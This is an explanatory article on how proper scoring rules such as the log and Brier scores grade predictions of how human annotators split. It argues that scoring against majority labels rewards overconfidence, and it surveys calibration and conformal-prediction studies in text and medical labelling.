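# Proper scoring rules for predicting how annotators and experts will disagree

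## What is being predicted, and what makes a scoring rule proper

Developers train and test many AI systems on labels that people supply. For example, a worker marks a comment as offensive or not offensive, or a doctor picks a diagnosis for a scan. Project teams often collect several labels for the same item, and the people who give them often disagree. Teams usually keep the most common label. Some researchers instead have the system predict how people's answers will split, such as what share of people would call a comment offensive.

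Comparing two systems at this task requires a way to grade the split each one predicts. Many grading methods come from the theory of *proper scoring rules*, which are penalties for probability forecasts designed so that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. The idea began in meteorology around 1950, and economists later used it to draw out people's beliefs.

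How much the task matters depends on how often the disagreement is real. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, argues that it makes sense to assume a single correct answer when asking whether an image contains a bird, but often not when asking whether a comment is toxic. She proposes the term "human label variation" for the plausible differences that remain when people give their best judgement. She cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who studied judgements about what one sentence implies about another and found plausible variation in at least a fifth of the data. She also notes that most papers introducing methods for learning from such variation still test them against a single label per item.

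### Annotator distribution, soft label, majority label

If 70% of all the people who might label a comment would call it offensive and 30% would not, those two shares are the comment's *annotator distribution*. Nobody observes this distribution, because that would mean asking everyone.

A research team has only a handful of votes. Suppose five people label the comment, and four say "offensive" and one says "not offensive". The shares among those five, 80% and 20%, make up the *soft label*, which is a rough estimate of the annotator distribution. If that distribution is 70/30, the closest a panel of five can come is 80/20 or 60/40, and both are off by ten percentage points.

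The *majority label* is "offensive" whether the panel splits three to two or five to nothing, because it records only the winning answer. If the five people are drawn independently from the population, about one panel in six will have a majority for "not offensive".

When predicting disagreement, a prediction of 0.7 means that 70% of people in the population would call the comment offensive. Someone used to ordinary classifiers may instead read it as a 70% chance that the comment really is offensive, which assumes there is a hidden fact to find out. The two readings call for different evidence. Under the first, if we pick one person at random from the population and ask for a label, the probability that they answer "offensive" is 0.7. The population share is therefore the probability of an observable event, so the whole theory of forecast evaluation applies to it.

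### Scoring rules and expected penalties

A *scoring rule* is a function that takes a predicted distribution and one observed label and returns a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat the number as a reward, while most of the more recent literature treats it as a penalty, so that lower is better. The two conventions differ only in sign.

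Write q for the prediction and q_y for the probability that it gives to label y. Two rules recur throughout the literature:

- The *log score* is −log q_y, where y is the label that the annotator gave. It depends on the prediction only through the probability of that one label.
- The *Brier score* is the sum, over all labels, of the squared difference between the predicted probability and 1 (for the observed label) or 0 (for the others).

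Under the Brier score, a prediction of 0.7 for "offensive" and 0.3 for "not offensive" receives a penalty of 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 if the annotator says "offensive" and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 if the annotator says "not offensive". Many texts use only one of the two squares for yes/no questions, which halves every score. Predictions still rank in the same order, because multiplying a scoring rule by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking.

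The *expected penalty* of a prediction is its average penalty when labels come from some distribution p, with each label weighted by its probability:

S(q, p) = Σ_y p_y S(q, y)

For the 70/30 comment, a prediction of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. A more confident prediction of 0.9 receives a penalty of only 0.02 when the annotator says "offensive" but 1.62 otherwise, so its expected penalty is 0.50. A hedged prediction of 0.5 also has an expected penalty of 0.50.

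A scoring rule is *proper* if predicting the true distribution always gives the lowest expected penalty, whatever that distribution is: S(p, p) ≤ S(q, p) for every p and q. It is *strictly proper* if no other prediction does as well. For the Brier score a little algebra settles the matter. Expanding the squares gives

S(q, p) = Σ_y (q_y − p_y)² + 1 − Σ_y p_y²

and only the first sum involves the prediction. It reaches zero when q equals p and nowhere else.

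Plausible-looking rules can fail this test. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) give the example of absolute loss, the distance between the predicted probability and the outcome coded as 1 or 0. On the 70/30 comment, an honest prediction of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a prediction of 1 has an expected loss of only 0.3. A system that minimises this loss will therefore predict with certainty that the comment is offensive, even if it has estimated the true shares exactly.

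The zero-one score is proper but not strictly proper. It gives a penalty of 1 when the annotator's label differs from the label with the highest predicted probability, and 0 when they match. On the 70/30 comment, predictions of 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 all have the same expected penalty, 0.3. No prediction has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution, but others tie with it.

Proper scoring rules were originally meant to encourage honest forecasts. Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules*, explains this with a tournament that goes back to John McCarthy's work of 1956: a forecaster states a distribution, an outcome is observed, and the forecaster receives a penalty. A rational forecaster states the distribution that minimises his expected penalty, which may not be the one he believes, so the organiser has to choose a penalty for which the two coincide. A statistical model has no belief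 to misreport, but the same mathematics applies. Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026), in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*, state that under a strictly proper rule, a model gets the best expected score if and only if its distribution matches the one that produced the data.

A system can learn how annotators disagree even when nobody has seen the annotator distribution of a single item. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) considers predictions that depend on some input, such as the text of a comment. It shows that under a strictly proper rule, the penalty averaged over inputs and outcomes together is lowest exactly when the prediction for practically every input equals the true distribution of outcomes given that input. Only strictly proper rules have this property. Minimising a strictly proper score therefore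 recovers the entire distribution of outcomes for each input, whereas minimising squared error, as in regression, recovers only the average.

### The curve behind every proper rule

A single construction produces every proper scoring rule, including the Brier score and the log score, which Brier and I. J. Good introduced separately in 1950 and 1952. McCarthy gave this characterisation for a finite set of outcomes in 1956. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, generalised it using convex analysis, and L. J. Savage developed his own version in the same year. Gneiting and Raftery supplied a rigorous statement for categories and a more general one for outcomes of any kind.

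Their theorem associates each proper scoring rule with a convex function, and each strictly proper rule with a strictly convex one. It assumes that penalties are finite, except that a prediction may incur an infinite penalty if it gave the observed label zero probability. When scores are penalties instead of rewards, the function's sign flips, which gives a concave function H, shaped like a hill.

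With two labels, the construction can be drawn as a graph. The horizontal axis is the share of people who say "offensive", from 0 to 1, and the hill sits above it. The penalties for a prediction of 0.9 come from the straight line that touches the hill at 0.9 without crossing it. The line's height at the right-hand end, where everyone says "offensive", is the penalty when an annotator says "offensive", and its height at the left-hand end is the penalty when an annotator says "not offensive". In between, the line's height at any true share is the expected penalty at that share, because an expected penalty is a weighted average of the two end values and such averages lie on the straight line between them.

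Propriety follows from the shape of the hill. The hill never rises above a line that touches it from above, so at a true share of 0.7 no touching line can be lower than the hill. The line that touches the hill at 0.7 is exactly as high as the hill there. If the hill curves everywhere, every other touching line is higher at that point.

For the Brier score with two labels the hill is H(p) = 2p(1 − p), with slope 2 − 4p. At 0.9 the height is 0.18 and the slope is −1.6. Following the line to the right-hand end gives 0.18 − 0.16 = 0.02, and following it to the left-hand end gives 0.18 + 1.44 = 1.62, the two penalties that came out of the definition earlier. Above 0.7 the line has height 0.50 and the hill has height 0.42. With more labels the recipe is the same, except that planes replace lines: the penalty for label y is

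S(q, y) = H(q) + h_y(q) − Σ_j q_j h_j(q)

where h_j(q) is the slope of H in the direction of label j. Putting in H(q) = 1 − Σ_j q_j² returns the Brier score.

The argument also works in reverse, from a proper rule to a hill. Under any proper rule, the expected penalty for each possible prediction is a straight line when plotted against the true share. The height of the lowest line at a given true share is the best expected penalty anyone can achieve there. The lower edge of a set of straight lines is always concave, so it serves as the hill. For the zero-one score, the hill has two straight sides that meet in a peak at one half. Every prediction above one half has its line along the same side, so these predictions all get the same expected penalty.

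The picture splits the expected penalty into two parts:

S(q, p) = H(p) + d(q, p)

The first part is the height of the hill at the true share, which statisticians call the *entropy* of the rule. Even a perfect prediction incurs it. The Brier entropy is 0.42 on the 70/30 comment, zero on a comment about which everyone agrees, and at its maximum of 0.5 on an even split. The second part, the *score divergence*, is the gap between the line and the hill. It is the added penalty for predicting the wrong share, so it is zero for a perfect prediction. For the prediction of 0.9, it is 0.50 − 0.42 = 0.08.

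For the Brier score, the divergence is the squared distance between the two distributions. For the log score, the entropy is Shannon's, −Σ_y p_y log p_y, and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_y p_y log(p_y / q_y). The order of p and q matters in the Kullback–Leibler formula, where the true shares p are both the weights and the numerators. *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* (Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl, 2013) prints it with the two distributions swapped. The swapped version would be a poor choice for small panels because, if all five annotators say "offensive", it is infinite for every prediction that gives the other answer any chance.

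Any strictly concave function can serve as H, so there are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and propriety alone is not enough to choose between them. All of them give the perfect prediction the best expected score, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

### Averaging over an item's annotators

So far each penalty has concerned one label from one person. When an item has several votes, scoring the prediction against every vote in turn gives the same number as comparing it with the soft label as a whole, whatever the scoring rule.

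Suppose k people label an item and k_y of them choose label y, so that the soft label is s_y = k_y / k. Add up the penalties for all k votes and divide by k. Votes for the same label incur the same penalty, so the sum collapses to one term per label:

(1/k) × (sum of penalties over the k votes) = Σ_y (k_y / k) S(q, y) = Σ_y s_y S(q, y) = S(q, s)

The right-hand side is the expected penalty if labels were drawn from the soft label s. The derivation does not require the rule to be proper. If the rule is proper, the average penalty splits into entropy and divergence as before, with s in place of p, and equals H(s) + d(q, s).

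With the log score, the average is −Σ_y s_y log q_y, the *cross-entropy* between the soft label and the prediction. Plank lists it among the measures that both vision and language researchers have used to compare models with human label distributions. With the Brier score, the average is the squared distance to the soft label, Σ_y (q_y − s_y)², plus 1 − Σ_y s_y². That second term depends only on the votes, so the predictor cannot change it.

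The panel that split four to one makes this concrete. Let a system predict the true shares, 0.7 and 0.3, and take natural logarithms.

| | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for each of the four "offensive" votes | 0.18 | 0.357 |
| Penalty for the one "not offensive" vote | 0.98 | 1.204 |
| Average over the five votes | 0.34 | 0.526 |
| Entropy of the soft label (fixed by the votes) | 0.32 | 0.500 |
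| Divergence of the prediction from the soft label | 0.02 | 0.026 |

In each column, the last two rows add up to the average. A system that predicted 0.8 would have had zero divergence and scored better than the system that predicted the true value, 0.7. The rule is still proper, because propriety concerns the average over all the panels that could be drawn from the population. Over those panels, predicting 0.7 has the lower expected Brier penalty, 0.42 compared with 0.44 for predicting 0.8. Some other measures of distance to a soft label don't guarantee that the true value has the best expected score when panels are small.

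Because the entropy term depends only on the votes, the scores of two systems tested on the same votes differ only through their divergences. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues conclude that the raw score and the divergence produce the same rankings, but see a mild advantage in the divergence because its ideal value is zero. The raw score is harder to interpret by itself, since an average Brier penalty of 0.34 may come from an excellent system on contentious comments or a poor one on easy comments. Gneiting and Raftery warn for this reason against comparing scores across different sets of cases. When items have unequal numbers of votes, a team must also decide whether to average within each item first, because pooling all the votes gives more weight to items with more annotators.

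### Why people disagree

A 70/30 split can have several causes. The comment may be ambiguous, so that both readings are fair. People may read it the same way but hold different values about what counts as offensive, and Plank cites research that links such differences to annotators' demographic and cultural backgrounds. Annotators may lack context, so that someone who sees only one line has to guess whether an apparent insult is a joke between friends. Some votes are mistakes, such as a lapse of attention or a misclick. Plank reserves the word "error" for these mistakes and distinguishes them from human label variation, but she lists separating the two in practice among the field's open challenges.

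A scoring rule cannot separate considered disagreement from error, because it uses only the prediction and the label, and neither records why the annotator chose that label. Suppose that 70% of people would call a comment offensive after careful thought, but one vote in ten is a random click, equally likely to be either answer. The expected share of "offensive" votes is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68. Every strictly proper rule gives its lowest expected penalty to a prediction of 0.68, so a system that predicted people's considered opinions correctly, at 0.70, would score slightly worse on average than one that also accounted for the random clicks.

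## Scoring against the majority label, and why it rewards overconfidence

Teams that collect several votes per item have long dealt with mistaken votes by taking the majority label and testing systems against it alone. In 2022 Plank described this kind of aggregation as still the most widely adopted way of handling disagreement. It works well for some questions, but on others a system can improve its score by predicting far more agreement than exists.

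### The case for a single label

The case for scoring against the majority label is strongest when a question has a correct answer. Suppose annotators judge whether an image contains a bird, and each is independently right with probability 0.7. In a panel of three, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. A majority of five is right with probability 0.837, and a majority of 25 with probability 0.98. This is the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting.

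On such a question, a 70/30 split only measures how often annotators make mistakes. A system that predicted the split exactly would have learned their error rate, but the user wants information about the bird.

Vote shares also understate how likely the leading answer is to be right. Suppose five of these annotators, each independently right with probability 0.7, split four to one between two answers that seemed equally likely beforehand. That split is (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7, times more probable if the four are right than if the one is. The leading answer is therefore correct with probability 0.93, although its vote share is 0.80.

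Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, found the same pattern in real data. They measured *calibration error*, the average gap between the stated confidence of a group of similarly confident predictions and how often those predictions are correct. Across 39 datasets labelled by people, treating vote shares as probabilities gave too little confidence in the leading answer. On one set of 800 sentence pairs, each with ten votes and a reference answer, the calibration error was 16.9% with human annotators but only 1.5% with language models, so the size of the problem depends on the annotators. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each annotator's error rates and weights the votes accordingly, tended to be too confident.

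There are also practical arguments for scoring against the majority label. A moderator has to remove a comment or leave it up, and a doctor has to choose a treatment, so many users want one answer. On the same budget, a team that buys one vote per item can label five times as many items as a team that buys five. Accuracy against a fixed answer key also means the same thing for every system, including those that give answers without probabilities.

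All of this supports majority labels when the minority is mistaken. If 30% of people find a comment offensive because they hold different values from the other 70%, a panel of 25 will show what most people think, but not that the 30% are wrong.

### Three ways to lose the 70/30 split

Suppose 70% of the population would call the comment offensive, and the other 30% have considered it just as carefully. A score based on a single label can fail to encourage a prediction of 0.7 for three reasons.

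Accuracy is one minus the average zero-one score, so it doesn't depend on how confident a prediction is. It neither rewards nor discourages overconfidence. As Plank points out, a model's top answer alone doesn't show how confident or trustworthy the model is.

A score can use the predicted probabilities and still go wrong. One natural choice is *expected agreement*: pick an annotator at random and credit the system with the probability it gave to that person's answer. If the system predicts "offensive" with probability q, its expected credit is

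0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This rises in a straight line up to q = 1. The honest prediction of 0.7 gets 0.58, while a prediction of 1 gets 0.70. One minus the credit is the absolute loss from the previous section.

The credit is also the chance of a match if the system picks its answer at random using its predicted probabilities. If 70% of the population says "offensive", someone who says it at random 70% of the time will agree with a random person 58% of the time, while someone who always says it will agree 70% of the time. The linear score causes this problem even without a majority vote, so keeping every individual vote would not fix it.

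Switching to a strictly proper rule, such as the Brier score, removes that fault but leaves another if the target is still the majority label. A strictly proper rule encourages the system to report the probability of whatever event it is scored on. With a majority label, that event is "most of the panel says offensive", and its probability depends on the size of the panel. For an odd number of annotators k, drawn independently, it is

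Σ C(k, j) × 0.7^j × 0.3^(k−j), summed over every j greater than k/2

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j annotators out of k. With five annotators, the terms for five, four and three "offensive" votes are 0.168, 0.360 and 0.309, which add up to 0.837. These are the same figures as in the bird example. There they measured how well a vote recovers the truth, and here they measure how far the target has moved from the population's split.

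| Annotators per item | Prediction with the lowest expected penalty | Expected Brier penalty for predicting 0.7 | Expected Brier penalty for predicting 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

With one annotator, the majority label is that person's vote, and a system scores best by predicting the true share of people who would choose the label. But with five annotators, a system that predicts 0.9 scores better than one that predicts the true share. Collecting more votes makes the majority label a more reliable record of what most people think, but a worse target for a system meant to predict how people split.

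A system that predicts 0.837 here forecasts five-person panels well, and it is overconfident only if someone reads its output as a population share. If the panel size is known and the votes are independent, one can convert the forecast back into a share, but the conversion quickly becomes unreliable as the panel grows. With 25 annotators, shares of 0.7 and 0.8 correspond to forecasts of 0.983 and 0.9996, so a tiny error in the forecast becomes a large error in the share.

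### Calibration when there is no single right answer

Developers often check a system's confidence by measuring its calibration error against majority labels. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that this check fails when annotators genuinely disagree. They consider an imaginary "oracle" that exactly predicts the observed vote shares for every item. Its top answer always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%. But its confidence is below 100% on every contested item, so it counts as badly calibrated under the standard measure. On the 70/30 comment, its confidence would be 70% and its accuracy 100%, an error of 0.3.

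They tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with 100 votes each on whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. On the roughly 1,500 pairs they used, the oracle had a calibration error of 0.25, while RoBERTa, a language model they had trained for the task, had an error of 0.14. Because the oracle's accuracy is always 1, its error of 0.25 means that the leading answer received 75% of the votes on average. ChaosNLI includes only pairs on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed, so the oracle's error would be smaller on ordinary data.

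Baan and colleagues then applied *temperature scaling*, a common way to correct a model's confidence after training. A classifier computes a raw score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, the temperature, before this conversion. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence and one below 1 raises it, but the top label stays the same.

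The correction cut RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance between its predictions and the vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and observed shares. The corrected model made fewer very bad predictions but also fewer nearly perfect ones. For comparison, Baan and colleagues built two artificial predictors from random samples of 20 votes per item. Both came far closer to the full set of 100 votes than RoBERTa did, with or without the correction.

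They propose replacing calibration error with this item-by-item distance, which they call a proper scoring rule. It is proper when predictions are compared with the annotator distribution itself. If each item has only one vote, the distance reduces to the linear score above, and putting all the probability on the most likely label again gives the best expected score.

Later work has tried to fix calibration by changing what counts as correct. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) treats the "correct" label as a single sample from the crowd's distribution. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) use the same idea to measure calibration error in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. They draw a label at random from each item's votes, compute the error, and average over 100 such draws. The oracle then counts as well calibrated, because the predictions it makes with 70% confidence agree with a random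 annotator 70% of the time.

This answers the objection about the oracle, but it doesn't replace an item-by-item comparison. Suppose half the comments in a test split 90/10 and half split 60/40. A system that always picks the leading answer and reports 75% confidence has no calibration error, even though it cannot distinguish the two kinds of comment.

### Fitting a system's confidence to the vote

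Tao and colleagues used their measure to study what happens when developers fit the temperature to majority labels. They started with an artificial dataset in which they knew the annotator distribution. It had three clusters of points. Annotators agreed completely on the two outer clusters and split 70/30 on the middle one, so the majority label there was always the same. The researchers trained a small neural network on majority labels, then fitted its temperature to majority labels too.

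Temperature scaling reduced calibration error against the majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised it against the annotators from 6.26% to 9.64%. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the network more confident. Two other standard methods, Platt scaling and histogram binning, had nearly the same error against the annotators, at 9.70% and 9.65%. Most of the error came from the contested cluster. If the clusters were equally large, a system that was certain of the majority label everywhere would have an error of 30% on a third of the points, or 10% overall, so all three methods came close to complete certainty.

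Two propositions generalise the result, and one shows that fitting to majority labels produces a temperature that is too low. It assumes a group of items with the same majority label, which only a fraction q of annotators would choose, and a model that already gives this label a probability above q. Lowering the temperature moves that probability towards 1, where the log score's penalty disappears, so the score against the majority label keeps improving. The best prediction for the full set of votes is close to q, which requires a higher temperature.

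A little algebra shows that the direction doesn't depend on the model being overconfident to begin with. Let z_k be the raw score for label k, s_k the share of votes for it, m the majority label and T the temperature. For each item,

log score against all votes = log score against the majority label + (z_m − Σ_k s_k z_k) / T

If the votes are split and the model gives the majority label the highest raw score, the last term is positive and shrinks as the temperature rises. As long as the term is positive on average, the best temperature is higher for the full set of votes than for the majority labels.

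The other proposition is that the error against the annotators grows, or at least does not shrink, as disagreement increases. This follows from two assumptions, that the model's confidence is roughly unrelated to how contested an item is and that the majority's share falls as the entropy of the annotator distribution rises. For example, if confidence stays at 0.95 while the majority's true share falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the gap widens from 0.05 to 0.35. The assumption about confidence is strong, since a good model should be less sure about contested items, and the gap could then grow more slowly or even shrink. However, the error rose steadily with disagreement in all three combinations of dataset and model that the researchers plotted.

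They also ran experiments on four established datasets, with two models on each:

- CIFAR-10H consists of small, blurry photographs with about 51 human votes each.
- ChaosNLI has 100 human votes per sentence pair.
- ISIC 2019 contains images of skin lesions, for which the researchers simulated nine dermatologists per image.
- DermaMNIST also contains images of skin lesions, at very low resolution, with five simulated annotators per image.

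The table gives the calibration error against the annotators, in percent, for different ways of choosing the temperature.

| Dataset and model | No correction | Fitted to majority labels | Fitted to all votes | Fitted to one random vote per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.97 | 4.29 | 1.51 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | 4.99 | 4.48 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 27.79 | 10.55 | 3.22 | 2.82 |
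| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 | 35.97 | 11.63 | 3.45 | 3.20 |
| ISIC 2019, EfficientNet-B4 | 25.87 | 18.72 | 9.76 | 10.09 |
| ISIC 2019, ViT-S/16 | 21.28 | 17.04 | 7.10 | 7.47 |
| DermaMNIST, ResNet-18 | 34.56 | 22.25 | 5.13 | 5.07 |
| DermaMNIST, ViT-S/16 | 37.55 | 24.65 | 3.29 | 3.28 |

Fitting to majority labels increased the error only in the artificial example. It reduced the error in all eight rows, because these larger models started out so overconfident that even a temperature that was too low was an improvement. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H, fitting to majority labels gave a temperature of 2.03, while fitting to the full set of votes gave 3.18. If the raw scores of two labels differ by 6, the uncorrected model gives the leading label a probability of 0.998. A temperature of 2.03 reduces this to 0.95, and 3.18 reduces it to 0.87.

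Dirichlet calibration is more flexible than temperature scaling because it adjusts every label's score using all the others. It still did worse in seven of the eight settings when it was fitted to majority labels. Fitting it to all the votes instead reduced the error by 55% to 87% compared with temperature scaling on majority labels.

Fitting to all the votes also improves strictly proper scores, but by varying amounts. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H, the average Brier score improved only from 0.112 to 0.110, while the log score improved from 0.363 to 0.293. For ResNet-18 on DermaMNIST, the Brier score improved from 0.687 to 0.629. The benefit on CIFAR-10H looks larger when measured by calibration error alone than by the Brier score.

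The medical results need more caution, because the simulated dermatologists disagree at rates that depend only on the lesion's consensus diagnosis. An obvious melanoma and a borderline one therefore have the same expected disagreement. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against relying on the absolute size of the errors in these two datasets.

### Why one random vote can be enough

The last column of the table is perhaps the most useful for anyone planning a dataset. Keeping one random vote per item worked about as well as using all the votes, with results within 0.6 percentage points in every row. Using the majority label, which also leaves one label per item, did much worse.

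A random vote for the 70/30 comment is "offensive" 70% of the time, so over many such comments the average log score is lowest for a forecast of 0.7. The majority label of a large panel is "offensive" nearly every time, so scoring against it favors a forecast near 1. Random votes are noisier, but the noise averages out over thousands of items, especially when the only thing to estimate is a single temperature. Tao and colleagues found that adding more items did not reduce the bias from majority labels.

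On CIFAR-10H, the error of the method fitted to majority labels increased with the number of annotations per image, as expected from the binomial calculation. The methods that used the votes themselves improved by less than 0.3 percentage points when the number of annotations per image rose from two to 51. These results apply to fitting one correction across a whole dataset, not to how many votes a team needs to score predictions fairly.

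Many datasets contain only the majority labels. For these, Tao and colleagues propose moving some probability from the majority label to the others before fitting the temperature. The amount depends on how far the model's confidence falls below 100%. This method reduced the error by 9% to 77% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. The smallest reduction came from one of the ISIC models, whose confidence was a poor predictor of how much the annotators disagreed.

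### When doctors disagree

Medicine is a harder case for both sides, because a patient does have some condition, but often nobody can establish which. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) points out that even histopathology, the microscopic examination of tissue that is the gold standard in dermatology, achieves only moderate agreement. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) discusses pathologists who classify bone marrow cells. A majority vote gives a borderline cell a definite label, so an accuracy of 94% against such labels is informative but doesn't mean the system is right about the patient 94% of the time.

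Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, studied the consequences for systems that return a list of possible diagnoses. Conformal prediction is a method for making such lists long enough to contain the correct label with a chosen probability. It uses labelled examples to set a cut-off, and the list includes every diagnosis the classifier scores above it. The guarantee holds only for the kind of label used to set the cut-off. If these are majority labels, the lists will contain the majority label as often as promised, but may leave out diagnoses that many experts would give.

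For the 70/30 comment, a list containing only "offensive" always includes the majority label, but it includes a random annotator's answer only 70% of the time. On dermatology data, Stutz and colleagues used majority labels to set the cut-off, aiming to cover 72% of diagnoses. Coverage of the experts' annotations fell short of that target by 10% on average.

Their remedy again relies on random sampling. For each example, they draw a label from the distribution of expert opinion, and they use these labels to set the cut-off. With one draw per example, the original guarantee holds. With several draws, the results vary less, but the guarantee weakens because repeated copies of one case are no longer comparable with a single new patient. If the target is 95% coverage, the proof guarantees only 90%, although coverage stayed close to 95% in experiments on artificial data. In either case, the guarantee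 concerns what experts would say, and a guarantee about the actual disease would require labels that record it.

Majority labels can also make a diagnostic system look more accurate than it is. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, found that standard evaluation severely overestimated performance at classifying skin conditions. They used the experts' opinions to generate many plausible sets of probabilities for the underlying conditions in each case, rather than choosing one diagnosis, and averaged the system's performance over these sets. The results could change by several percentage points. They still accept that a single fixed answer is adequate for many applications outside medical diagnosis.

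The practical advantages of single labels also weaken when annotators disagree. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* argues that forcing a definite label on uncertain cases biases the comparison against models that express uncertainty. It also cites 2018 research in which the rankings of medical imaging competitions changed with the choice of annotators and the method of combining their labels. Single labels therefore make systems comparable only if everyone uses the same ones.

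### When a majority target is still right

Sometimes a user wants to predict the vote itself. If a platform sends each reported comment to three moderators and removes it when at least two object, 0.784 is the correct forecast for the 70/30 comment and 0.7 is too low. The panels in the test should be the same size as the panels in use, because the correct forecast changes with panel size.

Scoring against the majority label also does little harm when almost everyone agrees. If 98% of people would give the same answer, even a system that assigns that answer 100% probability overstates their agreement by only two percentage points.

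For questions with a correct answer, an independent check such as a laboratory result is a better target than any vote. When no check is available, the majority label is a reasonable substitute if annotators are usually right and make their mistakes independently. If a misleading image gives each annotator only a 40% chance of being right, the majority vote of 25 annotators will be right just 15% of the time.

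Even when a system must make a single decision, the best decision may depend on how people split, so the majority label may not be enough. Suppose a platform wants to hide comments that at least a quarter of readers would find offensive. It must distinguish a share of 30% from a share of 3%, but the majority label is usually "not offensive" for both. A system can also use the split to decide when to withhold an answer. *Crowd-Calibrator* gives a classifier's top answer only if the classifier's prediction is close enough to the crowd's distribution.

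Some teams need to forecast both the majority vote and how the annotators will split. Tao and colleagues suggest fitting the system to the annotators first and then applying temperature scaling with majority labels. If the first step was also temperature scaling, the second undoes it, because dividing the raw scores by one temperature and then another is the same as dividing them once by the product of the two. A team that uses temperature scaling for both forecasts would have to keep two temperatures and report two numbers.

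## Scoring every annotator's label with the log score or the Brier score

A team that wants to predict how annotators will split can score its prediction against each annotator's vote with a strictly proper rule. Predicting the true share gives the lowest expected penalty however many votes each item has, although a small test set still gives a noisy score.

People who favor this approach disagree about which rule to use, and most of the argument is between the log score and the Brier score. Both are widely used. Of the two public forecasting tournaments that Waghmare and Ziegel mention, Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. Researchers who study annotator disagreement more often use the log score, usually under the name cross-entropy. In *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements*, Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues (2024) call it possibly the most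 widely used measure for comparing predictions with soft labels, although they favor measures of distance.

### The 70/30 comment under different rules

The table shows the expected penalty for several predictions when 70% of people would call the comment offensive. It includes a less common strictly proper rule, the *spherical score*, which divides the predicted probability of the observed label by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. A higher spherical score is normally better, so the table gives one minus the score to make it a penalty.

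| Predicted share saying "offensive" | Log score | Brier score | One minus spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.420 | 0.238 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.293 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.500 | 0.271 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.588 | 0.297 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.600 | 0.300 |

All three rules give 0.7 the lowest penalty, but they rank 0.5 and 0.9 differently. The log score penalizes 0.9 more than 0.5, the Brier score penalizes both equally, and the spherical score penalizes 0.5 more.

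The divergences explain the difference between the log and Brier scores. With two labels, a true share p and a prediction q, the Brier divergence is 2(q − p)², so predictions of 0.5 and 0.9, which are both 0.2 away from the truth, have the same divergence of 0.08. The log divergence is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For a prediction of 0.5 this is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.236 − 0.153, or about 0.082. For 0.9 it is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) = −0.176 + 0.330, or about 0.154. The Brier score depends on the difference between the predicted and true shares, while the log score depends on their ratio. The log penalty for predicting 0.9 is large because that prediction gives "not offensive" a share of 0.1, a third of its true share of 0.3.

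For small errors, the log divergence is roughly (q − p)² / (2p(1 − p)). This equals the Brier divergence when people split evenly, but is about 1.2 times as large when the true share p is 0.7, 2.8 times at 0.9 and 25 times at 0.99. The choice of rule therefore matters most for comments on which nearly everyone agrees.

The log score can even give a better score to a system that gets the majority wrong. On the 70/30 comment, a prediction of 0.43 has an expected log penalty of 0.759, slightly better than the 0.765 for a prediction of 0.9. The Brier score reverses this order, with penalties of 0.566 for 0.43 and 0.50 for 0.9. The 0.9 prediction is more useful to a moderator who only wants to know what most people think, but someone who needs to know whether a sizeable minority disagrees may find 0.43 less misleading because it shows that the comment is contested.

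### Likelihood and information

The total log score over a set of votes is the negative logarithm of the joint probability the system gave those votes, assuming annotators answer independently.

For the panel in which four people said "offensive" and one said "not offensive", a system that predicts "offensive" with probability 0.7 gives the five answers a probability of 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.072, and one that predicts 0.9 gives them 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.066. The answers are about 1.1 times as likely under the 0.7 prediction. The average Brier penalty is 0.34 for both systems, because 0.7 and 0.9 are equally far from 0.8, the share of the panel that said "offensive".

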